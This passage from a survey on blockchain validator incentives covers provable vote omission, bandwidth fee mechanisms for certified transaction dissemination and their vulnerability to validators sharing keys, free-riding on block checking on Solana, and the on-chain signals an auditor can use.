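A precommit that a proposer leaves out on purpose looks the same as one the network lost. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi review a 2019 proposal by Xian, Zhou and others to make omissions provable. Each validator signs a receipt for every vote it receives. If a proposer signs a receipt and then leaves the vote out, the receipt is evidence against the proposer.

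Proposers can avoid this by not signing receipts for the votes they plan to omit. The scheme therefore also has each validator report which others acknowledged its vote, and a group of specially chosen validators compares the reports. If many validators conspire against the same victims, the reports split into two groups. This works only if messages arrive within a known time, the conspiracy is large enough to stand out, and the validators comparing the reports are honest. A single proposer that drops one rival's vote would still go undetected. The survey lists this as an open problem and suggests that posting signed receipts to an outside chain might help.

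### Relaying data

The vote records on these networks don't show who forwarded transactions or blocks to other validators. Users usually pay only for transactions that get into a block, so validators bear the cost of forwarding the rest. This matters more on newer chains that distribute transactions before voting on their order.

*Bandwidth Fee Mechanisms for Certified Transaction Dissemination* (Fassman, Kelkar and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying for the forwarding itself. Validators report how much data they can carry and at what cost. A planner, which could be a service that users already submit transactions through, then gives each transaction a route. One validator, the source, sends the transaction to k others, and each signs to confirm receipt. The signatures form a certificate that the transaction is available.

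In the proposed mechanism, each user pays a fixed fee per transaction, and validators earn a fixed rate for the work the certificate records. The planner excludes validators whose reported cost is at or above that rate. It then goes through all possible routes in a fixed order, adding traffic to each as long as no validator exceeds its reported capacity and the route's reward does not exceed the user's fee. From block to block, the fee rises when traffic uses more than half the available bandwidth and falls when it uses less.

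Fassman and colleagues prove that no single validator gains by misreporting or by skipping its assignment, and that no single user gains by bidding falsely. This simplicity reduces capacity. When validators' bandwidth is the limit and each transaction needs three signatures, the mechanism may carry as little as about a seventh of the maximum possible traffic.

Two validators acting together can defeat it. If the receiver gives the source its signing key, the source can sign for both without sending any data, and the certificate looks the same as if the data had been sent. Fassman and colleagues prove that no mechanism that relies on public records alone can prevent this unless it carries no traffic. A large operator that runs several validators can easily share keys among them. The routes would have to avoid pairing validators with the same owner, but the chain often has no record of who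 owns them.

### Have validators signed without checking?

Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues predict that members will free-ride on checking when fines are limited. This free-riding does not show up in the record of votes, so clear cases are hard to document.

Solana's late voters are the closest documented example of free-riding. In the discussion of *Proposal for Enabling the Timely Vote Credits Mechanism on Solana Mainnet*, one participant who had helped test the change described them as "simply echoing" the rest of the network. They clearly relied on others to choose between forks, but they may still have processed every block, because a validator that falls behind can't produce valid blocks when its turn comes. The case therefore shows that some validators copy votes when it pays, which is the behaviour the theory is concerned with, but not that any of them skipped checking blocks.

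The new Solana rule might even encourage validators to skip checking blocks before they vote. Starry writes that validators have less than a second to receive, check and vote on a block for full pay, and that those with slow hardware will struggle. An operator with a slow machine could buy a better one or sign first and check afterwards. Delay penalties make copying harder, but they also make careful checking more expensive.

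### What an auditor can find on-chain

Late votes that are almost never wrong suggest that a validator is waiting on purpose. A slow machine also votes late, but it should miss votes and sometimes back losing forks as well. Comparing a validator with others in the same region helps rule out distance, since nearly all Solana validators averaged about one slot of latency wherever they were. Syndica's *Deep Dive Solana On Chain Activity August 2025* (2025) treats vote latency as one of four main measures of the network, and Rated includes it in its validator scores, so customers can see it. Solana defined vote latency by when a vote transaction landed, so the measure no longer applies in the same form now that votes aren't transactions.

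**Votes missing under one proposer.** Suppose a validator's votes are missing from 1% of all blocks but from 20 of the 200 that one proposer compiled. Chance would explain about two of those 20. The proposer may be omitting the votes, or the connection between the two validators may be poor. If the proposer's votes are also missing from the other validator's blocks, a poor connection or retaliation becomes more likely.

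A burst of votes for blocks that other validators confirmed long ago suggests that the validator sending them is collecting credits for time it spent offline.

**Blocks with few votes.** On Ethereum, a proposer whose blocks repeatedly receive fewer votes than its neighbours' may be releasing them late.

All these signs concern votes that are late, missing or unevenly recorded, so they don't appear when a validator votes promptly without checking the block, or when an operator checks each block once and votes with fifty validators.

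Suppose a committee of 100 has a quorum of 67, and 95 members vote on every block. If 29 of the 95 check blocks and the rest sign whatever arrives, an invalid block gets 66 votes and fails. If only 28 check, it gets 67 and passes. As long as every proposed block is valid, the chain records 95 votes each time, no matter how many members check.
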